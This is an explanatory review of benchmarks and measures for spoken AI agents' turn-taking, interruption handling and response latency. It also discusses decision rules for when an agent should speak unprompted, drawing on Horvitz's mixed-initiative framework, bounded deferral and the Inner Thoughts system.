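*EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used 200 conversations to test how well four voice models continue after an interruption. A simulated user interrupted each model at a fixed time after it began to speak, usually to add or change a requirement. Human reviewers wrote a checklist of what a correct continuation should contain, and a model passed only if it met every item. Grok Voice Agent passed 48.5 percent of the conversations, GPT-realtime 45.0 percent, Amazon's Nova Sonic 2 26.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 16.5 percent.

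The models made three main kinds of mistake. Sometimes they acknowledged the new information and then ignored it, for instance by agreeing to avoid caffeine and then recommending a drink that contained it. Sometimes they dropped a requirement they had been following before the interruption. At other times they answered only the interruption and never returned to the original request. Nova Sonic 2 mostly made the first mistake, while Gemini more often made the other two. Replies with any of these mistakes can sound fluent and arrive on time, so measuring latency won't detect the mistakes.

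To check whether the questions were simply too hard, Modi and colleagues repeated 48 conversations but supplied the same information after the model had finished speaking. Failures fell from 92 to 55. Interruptions therefore seem to cause a substantial share of the errors, though probably less than this drop suggests. The researchers had built the benchmark from conversations in which an automatic check had already flagged a failure, and such conversations are likely to go better on a second attempt even if nothing else changes. For the same reason, the pass rates don't show how often interruptions cause an agent to fail in everyday use.

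Text models have the same difficulty. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, gave text models new information while they were still reasoning about mathematics and programming problems. Performance fell by as much as 60 percent, even for models that did very well when nothing changed. An agent that delegates a question to a slower model can have this problem too. The speaking model may receive "two rooms" immediately, but the answer will still be wrong if the background model keeps calculating the price of one.

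## How is the timing of replies measured?

Researchers measure reply timing by playing speech to an agent and recording when it starts and stops talking. They need several measures because an agent can do well on any one of them and still be unpleasant to talk to. The results also depend on where the timing is recorded, which voice the agent uses and what counts as a reply.

### The main measures

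Most published tests use some of these six measures:

```
response latency      =  time the agent starts speaking  −  time the person's turn ends
takeover rate         =  cases in which the agent takes the floor  ÷  all cases
stop latency          =  time the agent falls silent  −  time the person starts speaking
recall                =  turn ends recognised  ÷  all turn ends
false-positive rate   =  pauses mistaken for turn ends  ÷  all pauses
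distance from people  =  average of |agent's gap − person's gap|
```

If the agent is quoting Ana the Friday price and falls silent 0.4 seconds after she starts to say "wait", its stop latency is 0.4 seconds. τ-Voice averages stop latency with response latency, so its figures are hard to compare with those of other tests.

A takeover rate is meaningful only if we know the situation. It should be close to 100 percent after a finished question and close to zero during a pause in the middle of a turn. Stop latency also depends on the situation. It should be short when the user interrupts, but if the user only murmurs "uh-huh", the agent should keep talking.

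Recall and the false-positive rate suit software that only detects the end of a turn. Distance from human timing penalises an agent for replying too early as well as too late. If Ben would have answered Ana 0.3 seconds after she finished, an agent that replies after 0.8 seconds is off by 0.5 seconds, and so is an agent that starts 0.2 seconds before she finishes.

### How a bad agent can score well

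An agent that starts talking at every silence gets a perfect score for answering questions. The table compares four invented agents, using the earlier illustrative example in which pauses average 0.4 seconds.

| Agent | Finished questions answered | Average latency | Pauses interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks at every silence | 100% | 0.0 s | 100% |
| Waits for 0.5 s of silence | 100% | 0.5 s | 29% |
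| Waits for 1.0 s of silence | 100% | 1.0 s | 8% |
| Never speaks | 0% | none | 0% |

Answered questions, latency and pauses need to be considered together, because an agent that speaks at every silence would score best on the first two, and an agent that never speaks would score best on pauses.

An average latency can also hide missed replies, because it includes only the replies that were sent. Suppose a user asks five easy questions and five hard ones. One agent answers the easy ones after 0.5 seconds and the hard ones after 2.5 seconds, so its average is 1.5 seconds. Another answers the easy ones after 0.5 seconds but never answers the hard ones, so its average is 0.5 seconds and it appears three times as fast.

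Reporting the share of questions answered next to the latency is clearer than counting each ignored question as a wait of, say, 10 seconds. That penalty would raise the second agent's average to 5.25 seconds, but its size is arbitrary.

### Full-Duplex-Bench v1

Lin, Lian and colleagues (2025) built *Full-Duplex-Bench*, the test that later work most often reuses or adapts. Its 727 short clips cover four situations: the speaker pauses, talks at length while the model should only listen, finishes a turn, or interrupts. The clips for pauses and turn ends come mostly from recorded conversations between people, and the interruptions are synthetic.

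An agent takes the turn if it says anything other than a backchannel. The test counts speech as a backchannel if it lasts less than a second and contains fewer than two words. This rule is easy to automate, but it misclassifies short answers. If Ana asks "Friday or Sunday?" and the agent says "Sunday", the test counts the answer as a backchannel.

| Model | Takes over in synthetic pauses | Takes over in recorded pauses | Takes over at turn ends | Latency at turn ends |
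|---|---|---|---|---|
| dGSLM | 93.4% | 93.5% | 97.5% | 0.35 s |
| Moshi | 98.5% | 98.0% | 94.1% | 0.27 s |
| Freeze-Omni | 64.2% | 48.1% | 33.6% | 0.95 s |
| Gemini Live | 25.5% | 31.0% | 65.5% | 1.30 s |

Moshi behaves much like the invented agent that speaks at every silence. It has the lowest latency in the table, but it took over about as often when the speaker was only pausing as when the speaker had finished. Freeze-Omni has a lower average latency than Gemini Live, but it answered only a third of the finished turns, and the average leaves out the turns it missed.

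JSALT's *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.0 model outputs*, an archive of test runs from a 2026 speech research project, contains even more extreme cases. One experimental version of PersonaPlex took over at every turn end with an average latency of 0.000 seconds, and it also took over in 97 percent of the synthetic pauses and 99 percent of the recorded ones. Another version averaged 0.007 seconds but took only 76 percent of the turns.

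These near-zero latencies may come from models that started before the speaker stopped. When a model starts early, its latency is negative, and the scoring software replaces it with zero. A model that begins a full second early therefore gets the same latency as one that begins exactly when the speaker stops.

For interruptions, the test also uses a language model to rate the content of the new answer from 0 to 5. Moshi began its answer after 0.26 seconds on average but scored 0.8, while Freeze-Omni took 1.4 seconds and scored 3.6.

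An average of 59 people listened to each backchannel clip and said "hmm" or "yes" wherever it felt right. The test divides each clip into 200 ms windows and compares the timing of the model's backchannels with that of the listeners. A score of 0 means identical timing and 1 means no overlap. Gemini Live had the best score, 0.90, so none of the models came close to the human pattern.

### Speaking while the agent speaks

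The next version, *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025), tests an agent that is already talking when it hears another voice. It uses four kinds of overlapping speech: an interruption, a backchannel, a remark to somebody else, and a stranger talking in the background. The researchers made the remarks to somebody else quieter and more muffled, as if the user had turned away from the microphone.

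An agent should stop and answer an interruption, and carry on through the other three. The table shows how often five agents did so.

| Agent | Answers an interruption | Stop latency when interrupted | Carries on after a backchannel | Carries on after a remark to someone else | Carries on after background speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78% | 0.23 s | 70% | 2% | 4% |
| Freeze-Omni | 72% | 1.42 s | 80% | 25% | 25% |
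| Moshi | 50% | 1.16 s | 6% | 19% | 7% |
| Gemini Live | 33% | 2.20 s | 93% | 99% | 30% |
| Nova Sonic | 24% | 2.25 s | 98% | 90% | 98% |

Lin and colleagues describe two strategies. GPT-4o Realtime is responsive and stops talking when it hears almost any voice. That works well for interruptions, but it also answered 91 percent of the remarks meant for somebody else. If Ana told a visitor at the door to come in, the agent would probably have replied to her. Nova Sonic keeps talking when it hears other voices. It ignored nearly all the background speech, but it also talked through 71 percent of real interruptions. A test with only interruptions would have ranked GPT-4o Realtime first and Nova Sonic last, and a test with only background speech would have reversed them.

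These agents date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better at both. Stop latency is still hard to interpret, because an agent sometimes falls silent without being prompted. Popoca Moran and colleagues checked for this in their freight calls by including moments when the simulated trucker said nothing. GPT‑Live stopped talking after 20 of 29 backchannels, but some of these apparent errors may have been ordinary pauses. It also stopped in 13 of 29 moments when the trucker said nothing, because it often pauses for about a second in the middle of an answer. The two cascaded agents never stopped in those moments, so their stops after backchannels were reactions to the backchannels.

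### Whole conversations with an automated examiner

Short clips can't show whether an agent keeps its timing over several minutes. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses another speech model, GPT-Realtime, as an examiner that talks with the agent. The examiner works through a list of goals, such as asking for a table, giving the number of guests and confirming the time, and moves on only when the agent has dealt with the current one.

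The tasks cover everyday requests, corrections ("Oh, please make it hot"), references to things mentioned earlier ("the quieter one") and unsafe requests. A fast examiner interrupts and gives backchannels, while a slow one waits for the agent to finish. Afterwards, a language model rates each change of speaker from 1 to 5 for timing and for how well the agent followed the request. It also gives each specialised task an overall score.

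Most of the difference between the two models disappeared with a slower examiner, though the tasks were the same. In the tasks with references to earlier things, GPT-Realtime scored 4.51 and Moshi 2.76 with the fast examiner, compared with 4.12 and 3.84 with the slow one. The examiner was also a copy of GPT-Realtime, which may handle its own conversational habits better than another model does.

An examiner that adapts to each agent makes the test more realistic but less controlled. If one agent misunderstands the first request, the examiner repeats it, and from then on that agent is having a different conversation from the others.

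### TurnBench

*TurnBench*, released in August 2026, returns to recorded human conversations but labels them much more carefully. Its 30 hours of audio come from 53 pairs of voice actors, who talked in separate soundproof booths. The 154 conversations cover six types, from casual chat to argument. Three people labelled every stretch of speech, and the test uses only labels on which at least two agreed. These labels mark 8,197 turn ends and 4,254 pauses within a turn.

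A system gets credit for detecting the end of a turn if it reacts between 0.25 seconds before and 3 seconds after that point. Reacting during a pause counts as a false positive. Systems with a false-positive rate above 15 percent rank below all the others, so an oversensitive model can't rank well by reacting constantly to raise its recall.

The table shows 7 of the 14 systems. Voice activity projection, which forecasts who will speak over the next two seconds, has the highest recall among the systems within the limit.

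| System | Recall | False-positive rate | Median latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, silence only | 95.5% | 52.5% | 282 ms |
| Voice activity projection | 84.5% | 5.5% | 368 ms |
| Kyutai, sound and words | 77.3% | 5.9% | 1,007 ms |
| Loudness threshold | 71.8% | 63.2% | −117 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1,234 ms |
| OpenAI, sound and words | 30.3% | 1.8% | 793 ms |
| Moshi | 23.3% | 4.4% | 702 ms |

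Without the limit, OpenAI's silence detector would rank first with a recall of 0.955, although it wrongly classified more than half of the pauses as turn ends. OpenAI's other detector, which waits when the words seem unfinished, made almost no such errors but detected fewer than a third of the turn ends in time.

The latencies in the last column don't all measure the same thing. A detector's latency ends when it detects the end of the turn, while the latency for Gemini and Moshi ends at the first sound of the reply. An agent built on voice activity projection might therefore take longer than 368 ms to reply, because it might still have to prepare its answer.

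The actors were faster than every system that stayed within the limit. When speakers changed smoothly, the next speaker started a median of 151 ms before the previous turn ended. An agent with the same timing might not get a perfect score, because some of those starts probably came more than 250 ms early, outside the scoring window.

The type of conversation made little difference to how many turn ends the systems recognised, but every system raised more false alarms about interruptions in casual talk than in arguments. Friends produce many backchannels when they chat, and a detector can easily mistake one for an attempt to interrupt.

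### Comparing agents with people

In *SPEARBench*, Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared seven speech models with the people who had answered the same questions. They played the models 5,419 short excerpts of recorded conversation, each ending with a question, and timed the answers. The models' average latencies ranged from 959 to 2,724 ms, compared with 742 ms for people.

The real difference is probably larger, because the averages leave out answers that overlapped with the question. People overlapped in 34 percent of their answers, by about half a second. Counting those overlaps as negative gaps lowers the human average to roughly 0.3 seconds. Most of the models never overlapped, so their averages would stay the same.

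GPT-audio-1.5, the fastest model in the comparison, had an easier task because it doesn't process speech as it arrives, so it didn't have to detect whether the person had finished. Thebaud and colleagues acknowledge that their timings depend partly on the software each company uses to provide its model.

An agent can match people's average response time without matching their timing in any single exchange. Suppose a person waits 0.2 seconds before one answer and 1.0 second before another, while an agent waits 1.0 second before the first and 0.2 seconds before the second. Both average 0.6 seconds, but the agent differs from the person by 0.8 seconds each time.

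Fukuda, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *M3-DuplexBench*, use a measure that catches this. At each turn end in a recorded conversation, they compare the model's latency with the gap that the human partner left at the same point, and average the differences. These are the results for some of the models in casual English conversation:

| Model | Turn ends answered | Pauses interrupted | Average latency | Average distance from human gap |
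|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi-RL | 95.8% | 25.5% | 0.58 s | 1.47 s |
| PersonaPlex-RL | 93.1% | 36.5% | 0.97 s | 1.64 s |
| BayLing-Duplex | 88.8% | 33.3% | 1.67 s | 1.42 s |
| DuplexCascade | 69.6% | 0.3% | 4.92 s | 4.00 s |

BayLing-Duplex took almost three times as long to answer as Moshi-RL, but their timing was about equally close to the human partner's. Both were off by about 1.4 seconds on average, which is several times longer than a typical human gap. BayLing-Duplex was closer by 0.05 seconds, a difference well within the margin of error.

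Distance from human timing, like average latency, leaves out turn ends the model never answered. It also uses one person's gap as the correct one, although the same person might have answered a little sooner or later without anybody noticing.

### Where the clock stands

Companies often measure latency between two points inside their own software. To measure how much this matters, Popoca Moran and colleagues timed the two cascades and GPT‑Live from the caller's side in their freight tests. A program played the same 47 recorded lines to each system and logged when each line ended and when an audible answer came back.

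To check the program, they first connected it to a simulated agent that always started talking after a known delay. On the connection that stayed within one computer, the largest error in 240 turns was 86 ms. They then divided the caller's wait into three parts:

```
caller's wait  =  time for the speech to reach the system
               +  time the system counts
               +  time for the answer to reach the caller
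```

The system's own figure includes only the middle part. The table lists the two cascades by the names of their open-source frameworks, Pipecat and LiveKit.

| System | Median latency by its own clock | Median wait on the caller's side |
|---|---|---|
| Pipecat | 2,371 ms | 2,616 ms |
| LiveKit | 2,417 ms | 3,090 ms |
| GPT‑Live | 800 ms | 2,445 ms |

Pipecat and LiveKit were almost equally fast by their own measurements, but the caller waited nearly half a second longer for LiveKit, whose audio went through a distant server. Pipecat's figure was 9 percent below the caller's actual wait, and LiveKit's was 22 percent below.

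The discrepancy is largest for GPT‑Live. OpenAI advertises a latency of 0.8 seconds on Full-Duplex-Bench v1 but doesn't say where in the audio path it measured this. The figure matches the model's own timestamps, but the caller waited three times as long. Both figures are correct because they were measured at different points.

The result also depends on which sound counts as the start of the reply. GPT‑Live often begins with a filler such as "mm" or "let me check". It was 471 ms faster than Pipecat when timed to the first sound of any kind, but only 171 ms faster when timed to the actual answer, a difference that could be due to chance. The program skipped fillers by ignoring any sound shorter than 0.6 seconds. But Pipecat sometimes opened its answer with a brief "Perfecto, Carlos" and then paused. The program ignored those openings too, which made Pipecat look slower than it was.

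The exact waits may not apply elsewhere, because one person recorded all the spoken lines and the calls did not pass through a telephone network, which would have lengthened every wait. Anyone can still use the method by connecting the same program to another agent and checking the program's timing against a known delay.

### Do repeated tests agree?

Scores can change a great deal when researchers repeat a test with slightly different settings. PersonaPlex can speak in several voices, and JSALT ran it through Full-Duplex-Bench v1 with two of them, keeping everything else the same. With one voice, it took over in 23 percent of the synthetic pauses and answered finished turns after 0.40 seconds. With the other, the figures were 64 percent and 0.02 seconds.

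This probably explains why published figures for PersonaPlex disagree. Its developers reported takeovers in 58 percent of synthetic pauses and 66 percent of recorded ones. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* repeated the test and found 30 percent across both sets, almost exactly what JSALT measured with the more patient voice. The paper also retested Freeze-Omni. Most scores were close to the originals, but the model took the turn after 57 percent of interruptions, compared with 87 percent in the first study.

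The same model can score very differently on different tests. Moshi took over in 98 percent of recorded pauses in Full-Duplex-Bench v1, 26 percent in M3-DuplexBench and 4 percent in TurnBench. Part of the difference comes from how takeovers are counted. Fukuda and colleagues point out that v1 can include speech that began before the pause, whereas they count only replies that begin around or during it. TurnBench also used much longer recordings, in which Moshi gradually fell silent, so it made few false cut-ins but missed 77 percent of the turn ends.

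Another problem is that companies can change or remove commercial models at any time. Popoca Moran and colleagues had to discard their first set of GPT‑Live calls when OpenAI withdrew the version they had tested.

### Synthetic speech and missing context

Many of these tests use synthetic speech because it is cheap and exactly repeatable. For example, the v2 examiner uses a synthetic voice so that every agent receives the same kind of audio. But synthetic speakers hesitate less naturally than people, and agents use such cues to tell a pause from the end of a turn.

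The evidence is mixed on how much it matters whether the test speech is synthetic or recorded. In Full-Duplex-Bench v1, Freeze-Omni interrupted synthetic pauses more often than recorded ones, while Gemini Live did the opposite. The differences were larger in M3-DuplexBench, where PersonaPlex took 1.41 seconds to answer in recorded chat and 0.35 seconds when a synthetic voice asked it factual questions. However, those conversations also differed in kind, and the end of a factual question is easier to detect than the end of a story told to a friend.

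Cutting a clip out of its conversation may distort the results more. Fukuda and colleagues gave Moshi either a single turn or the same turn after up to two minutes of the original conversation. Moshi was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to speak at a turn end than in a pause when given the single turn, but 54 points more likely when given the conversation before it. For PersonaPlex, the difference barely changed, from 62 points to 67. Isolated clips can therefore make one model look far worse than it would be in use while having little effect on another's results.

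### Do the scores predict what listeners think?

Nobody has yet shown that agents that score better on these tests are more pleasant to talk to. Lin and colleagues state that Full-Duplex-Bench v1 does not link the behaviour it measures to human preferences, and they leave developers to decide which behaviour is desirable. Thebaud and colleagues leave a check against human judgements to future work.

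The v2 test comes closest. Human raters scored 120 of its conversations, and their ratings for timing correlated with the language model's at 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so the model's ratings account for a little under 40 percent of the variation in the human ones. Lin and colleagues consider this good enough for the model to stand in for human raters. That may be true for comparing agents whose scores are far apart, but the correlation is weak support for ranking two agents with similar scores. The raters were also judging other people's conversations, and the study did not examine whether they preferred agents with shorter latencies or fewer takeovers.

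Natural conversation between people can score poorly on these measures. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* applies the v1 measures to French recordings. In telephone calls between friends and relatives, people took over in 19 percent of the pauses and at only 77 percent of the turn ends. The researchers picked turn ends where the other person responded within a second, so some of the missing 23 percent were probably one-word answers that the rule treats as backchannels. After an interruption, people took 1.6 seconds to respond, compared with 0.35 seconds for PersonaPlex. Training an agent to beat these human scores could easily make it less natural.

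SPEARBench includes an automatic score for natural turn-taking, which is higher when the timing is easier to predict from other conversations. Five of the seven models scored higher than the people they were imitating. An agent that always waits its turn is more predictable than a person, so it can score higher without being more natural.

The experiments that asked people to rate slower and faster spoken agents compared delays that differed by a second or more. It is unknown whether users would care about a 200 ms difference between two agents on a leaderboard, and they might well care more about how often each agent cuts them off.

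## When should an agent speak without being asked?

An agent should speak without being asked when it is likely to help more than it disturbs, unless waiting a little longer would be better. The help and the disturbance are hard to estimate, but the calculation for weighing them is simple and predates today's voice assistants.

### Horvitz's rule

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) proposed a rule for software that offers unrequested help. His example was LookOut, a program that read a person's incoming email and estimated the probability that they wanted to arrange a meeting. If the probability was high enough, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. LookOut could also appear as an animated character that spoke to the user and understood answers such as "sure" and "go away". Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, still presented the paper to students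 in 2026 as the foundational framework for systems that act unprompted.

The program cannot be certain what the person wants, so each decision has four possible outcomes.

| | Help is needed | Help is not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent speaks | Useful intervention | Needless interruption |
| Agent stays silent | Missed opportunity | Correct silence |

Horvitz gives each outcome a value and has the program choose whichever action has the higher expected value. The rule is easier to use if staying silent counts as zero. Let p be the probability that help is needed, B the benefit of speaking when it is, and C the cost of speaking when it isn't. Then:

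```
expected value of speaking  =  p × B  −  (1 − p) × C

speak if   p × B  >  (1 − p) × C
that is,   p  >  C / (C + B)
```

Suppose Ben tells his friends that the last train home leaves at ten, but the agent knows it leaves at nine. If nobody else would notice the mistake, correcting it has a benefit of 6. If the friends would have caught it themselves, the interruption has a harm of 3. The threshold is 3 / (3 + 6), or one third, so the agent should speak if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the mistake will stand. The units don't matter, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit.

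The threshold also depends on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the person is concentrating on something else. If Ben were in the middle of a difficult explanation and the harm from an interruption were 12 instead of 3, the threshold would rise to two thirds. A person in a hurry loses more when help doesn't come, which lowers the threshold.

Horvitz adds the option of asking the person first. A question usually disturbs people less than an unwanted action, but it is less useful than doing what they need. Suppose that "Shall I check the train times?" has a value of 4 when help is needed and -1 when it isn't. With the other values unchanged, the agent should stay silent when the probability that help is needed is below 20 percent, ask when it is between 20 and 50 percent, and give the correct time when it is above 50 percent. Asking instead of acting probably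 reduces disturbance less in speech than on a screen, since even a short question takes up a speaking turn.

### When waiting is better than speaking

So far the agent has compared speaking now with never speaking. It could also wait one more turn to see whether the friends correct the train time themselves.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the friends won't fix the mistake themselves. This is above the threshold of one third, so speaking now is better than never speaking. If the agent waits one turn, it will learn whether they fix the mistake, but a correction then is worth only 5, because the friends will have started to plan around the wrong time. If they do fix it, the agent says nothing and gains nothing.

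```
speak now      =  0.5 × 6  −  0.5 × 3  =  1.5
wait one turn  =  0.5 × 5  +  0.5 × 0  =  2.5
```

The agent should wait, even though speaking passed the threshold. The two options are equal when 0.5 times the delayed benefit is 1.5, so the delayed benefit must be 3 to break even. A correction could therefore lose nearly half its value in one turn and still be worth delaying.

An agent that waits before correcting a group's mistake avoids some needless interruptions, but every correction that is needed becomes less valuable. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how likely the group is to leave the mistake uncorrected.

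| Chance that the group won't fix it | Value of speaking now | Value of waiting, if the benefit falls to 5 | Break-even delayed benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 90% | 5.1 | 4.5 | 5.7 |

At 90 percent, the agent should speak at once because it would learn little by waiting. At 20 percent, it would never speak under the basic rule. If it has the option to wait, it can stay silent now and correct the time one turn later if nobody else has.

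An agent should speak immediately when its message would help now but not a turn later. For example, if Chloe says she is about to pour bleach into vinegar, which would release a poisonous gas, a warning one turn later may be worth nothing. The more serious the possible harm, the less likely it has to be to justify a warning. If a timely warning has a value of 300 and a needless one has a value of -3, the agent should speak whenever the danger is more than about 1 percent likely.

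The example assumes that waiting one turn will show whether anyone corrects the mistake, but in a real conversation it may not. The friends might move on to restaurants and return to the train five minutes later, or notice the mistake only when they look up the ticket. The case for waiting weakens as the agent learns less from each turn. Jarvis, the group agent that waits after a false statement to see whether anyone corrects it, relies on the same reasoning.

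### How people leave room for self-correction

People also tend to let speakers correct their own mistakes. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), used recorded conversations to study how people deal with slips of the tongue, misheard words and misunderstandings. Speakers corrected themselves far more often than others corrected them. Listeners almost never interrupted to point out a problem, and they often stayed silent slightly longer than usual after the speaker's turn, which gave the speaker another chance to fix it.

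Listeners often pointed out the wrong word without correcting it, even when they knew the right one. In one recording, Ken mentions a waiter, Al repeats "Wait-er?" and Ken replies, "Waitress, sorry." An agent could similarly ask Ben "Ten o'clock?", which is close to Horvitz's option of asking first. When listeners did supply a correction, they often softened it with "You mean …?" or made it a joke. Schegloff and colleagues suggest that adults correct children more freely, and perhaps anyone who is still learning. So a language tutor might reasonably interrupt more than an agent among friends.

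Kendrick (2015), in *The intersection of turn-taking and repair*, measured how long listeners wait before raising a problem with what someone has just said, for instance by asking "What?" or "Who?" In just over nine hours of video of friends and families talking in English, the most common gap before 169 such turns was about 700 ms, compared with about 300 ms before answers to yes-or-no questions in the same recordings.

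Courtesy explains only part of that delay. Kendrick found that listeners also used the time to work out what they had heard. One man asked his friend to repeat a word and then said it himself before the friend could reply. Others raised their eyebrows or looked puzzled, which sometimes prompted the speaker to explain without being asked.

Outright corrections followed a different pattern, with a median gap of 274 ms, about as short as the gap before an ordinary answer. Kendrick timed only 12 of them, but this small sample does not support the idea that people pause politely before correcting someone. People do seem selective about what they correct. Counting cases that came too late to time, only 14 of the 222 problems that listeners raised were corrections, and nine of those concerned names or numbers.

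An agent that copied people would therefore let many mistakes pass, rather than delay every correction by 700 ms. But this research mostly concerns trouble with speaking, hearing and understanding, where the speaker usually knows what they meant to say. Ben may not know that the train leaves at nine, so giving him time to correct himself may not help.

### What a badly timed interruption costs

An agent can also make a message less disruptive by waiting, because the same message does less harm at some moments than at others. Most of the evidence comes from people working alone at a computer.

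Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people tasks that took about 30 seconds each, such as adding numbers, answering questions about a passage and filling in a form. Everybody also did extra tasks of about 20 seconds, choosing a headline for a news summary or deciding whether to trade a share. The extra task appeared in the middle of a main task for half the participants and between two main tasks for the others.

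Bailey and Konstan found that people interrupted in the middle of a task took 3 to 27 percent longer to finish, made twice as many errors, reported 31 to 106 percent more annoyance and had twice the increase in anxiety, compared with people interrupted between tasks. Both groups did the same work, so the difference came from the timing alone. Bailey and Konstan point out that delaying a message by a few seconds can be enough to let the person reach the end of a task.

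Some researchers have chosen when to interrupt people based on an earlier theory that people free up mental resources when they finish one task and commit them again when they start the next. The theory doesn't predict every result. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions* (2025), 48 students learned a sequence of six quick steps designed to fall into two groups of three. Interruptions were most disruptive just before the third step, but an interruption between the two groups was not clearly less disruptive than one before the second step. The researchers had also expected certain sequences to make the third step especially vulnerable to interruption, but the choice of sequence made no difference.

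The timing of an interruption can affect people's mood even when it doesn't affect their work. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey predicted the best moments to interrupt using breakpoints that other people had marked while watching videos of the tasks. Interrupting at those moments reduced annoyance and frustration, but it did not help people resume their work faster.

These experiments can't show how much an interruption disrupts a conversation. The participants had to stop and complete the extra task, whereas friends on a call can ignore an agent's remark. But a spoken remark interrupts everyone at once. The ends of topics and decisions are plausible breakpoints in a conversation, since the speakers have finished one thing and not yet started another.

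### Waiting with a deadline

An agent that waits for a good moment to speak may wait too long. Bounded deferral limits the wait. If the person is busy when a message arrives, the software holds it until they are free or a maximum time has passed.

Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (2005), checked how long a message would wait for a busy user to become free. They collected records from 113 colleagues at Microsoft who had written their own rules for when they counted as busy, based on the program they were using and whether there was a conversation nearby. Over three working days, their 4,803 busy spells lasted 43 seconds on average, and most ended within one or two minutes. A message that arrives at random is more likely to fall in a long spell than a short one, so the average wait would probably be slightly longer, about 53 seconds given the spread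 of durations they report.

They then calculated that, over one week of email, a four-minute limit would have cut the alerts reaching two of these colleagues while they were busy from 20 to 4 for one and from 80 to none for the other. These figures come from matching email against activity records, so they don't show whether the two people would have liked the delay.

Achlioptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, worked out how long the limit should be. They assume that the person wants the message and that interrupting them costs nothing once they are free. In the simplest version of their model, a busy person is equally likely to become free in each passing second. Another second of waiting is then worthwhile as long as:

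```
value lost per second of delay
    <  cost of interrupting × chance per second of becoming free
```

When busy spells average 43 seconds, a busy person has about a 1 in 43 chance of becoming free each second. If avoiding an interruption is worth 3, each second of waiting gains an average of 3/43, or about 0.07. A message worth 6 that steadily loses all its value over five minutes loses 0.02 per second, so the software should wait until the person is free. If the message loses its value over one minute, it loses 0.1 per second, and the software should deliver it immediately.

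A deadline makes sense when a message loses value slowly at first and then quickly, as a message about hotel prices does when Ana pays. The agent should look for a lull in the conversation and, if none comes, interrupt just before she books. To do this, it must recognise that she is about to pay, which is harder than noticing that someone has stopped typing.

### Inner Thoughts

Language models let an agent judge a possible remark in light of the whole conversation, instead of estimating the probability that a user has one particular need. For example, in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built an agent for group text chats that continually drafts private thoughts and posts one only if it has a strong enough reason to speak.

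A common approach is to predict who will speak next. In an initial test of this approach, GPT-4o used the last five messages of a group chat to pick the next speaker. It was correct 70 percent of the time when the latest message was addressed to someone, but only 12 percent of the time when anyone could respond, which is no better than guessing. The earlier messages show who is expected to answer a question, but not who will want to join in.

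Liu and colleagues then asked 24 people to review their own group chats and explain why they had spoken or held back. The most common reason was relevance, with 77 mentions. The others included filling a gap in what the group knew, keeping the conversation balanced, avoiding repetition and correcting something urgently. The agent uses eight such criteria in a cycle of five steps:

1. **Trigger.** A new message arrives, or nobody writes for 10 seconds.
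2. **Retrieval.** The agent searches its memory for facts, interests and earlier thoughts related to the latest message.
3. **Thought formation.** A language model drafts some quick reactions and some more considered thoughts, each under 15 words.
4. **Evaluation.** The model gives its two best reasons for and against posting each thought, then rates its motivation to post it from 1 to 5.
5. **Participation.** The agent posts its highest-rated thought if the score passes a threshold. Otherwise, it usually stays silent.

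The score is the average of the ratings the model considers likely, weighted by their probability. If the model gives a 30 percent probability to a rating of 3, 50 percent to a 4 and 20 percent to a 5, the score is 3.9. It also rises by 2 percent for each step since the agent last spoke, so after three silent steps 3.9 becomes about 4.14.

The threshold depends on whose turn it is. If somebody addresses the agent, it posts its best thought whatever the score. If the turn is open, the thought's score must pass the ordinary threshold, and if the turn belongs to someone else, it must pass a separate threshold for interrupting. The agent also keeps unused thoughts so it can post them later. In one example, it held back a remark about its morning run until the conversation turned to the weather. But it never calculates whether waiting would make a remark more or less valuable.

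To evaluate Inner Thoughts, Liu and colleagues generated 100 short conversations among four AI participants. The participants used the method in half of them. In the other half, one model predicted the next speaker and another wrote a message to suit that speaker's personality. Ten people compared the conversations in pairs and preferred Inner Thoughts 82 percent of the time. They also rated it higher on all seven questions, including whether the participants took turns appropriately.

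This is good evidence for the whole system but weaker evidence for its timing. The two versions differed in what the participants wrote as well as when they wrote it, and several of the raters' complaints about the alternative concerned its content, such as participants ignoring each other's questions. Liu and colleagues chose simulated conversations partly because people in their pilot studies had found it hard to notice the timing of an agent's messages.

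Twelve people also tested the agent, chatting in pairs about hobbies, travel and weekends. Each pair tried three versions. Six people preferred the version with a moderate threshold of 3.59, four preferred the one that talked almost constantly, and two preferred the one with a threshold of 4.09. Seven named the 4.09 version as the worst, mostly because it contributed so little.

The group is too small to establish the best threshold, but the result fits Horvitz's rule. A needless remark does little harm in a casual typed chat, so the threshold should be low. It should probably be higher in speech, where others can't comfortably talk while the agent is speaking. A spoken version would also have to be faster, and Liu and colleagues suggest that it might score thoughts on fewer criteria, such as relevance and coherence.

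### Whose costs and benefits?

All these rules depend on numbers that nobody knows precisely. How much an interruption bothers someone varies from person to person and from hour to hour. Liu and colleagues' participants disagreed about whether the constantly talking agent was good company, and the researchers had to set its thresholds by trial and error. Groups make this harder. If Chloe wants the hotel prices while Ben is trying to finish a sentence, the agent has to weigh helping her against interrupting him.

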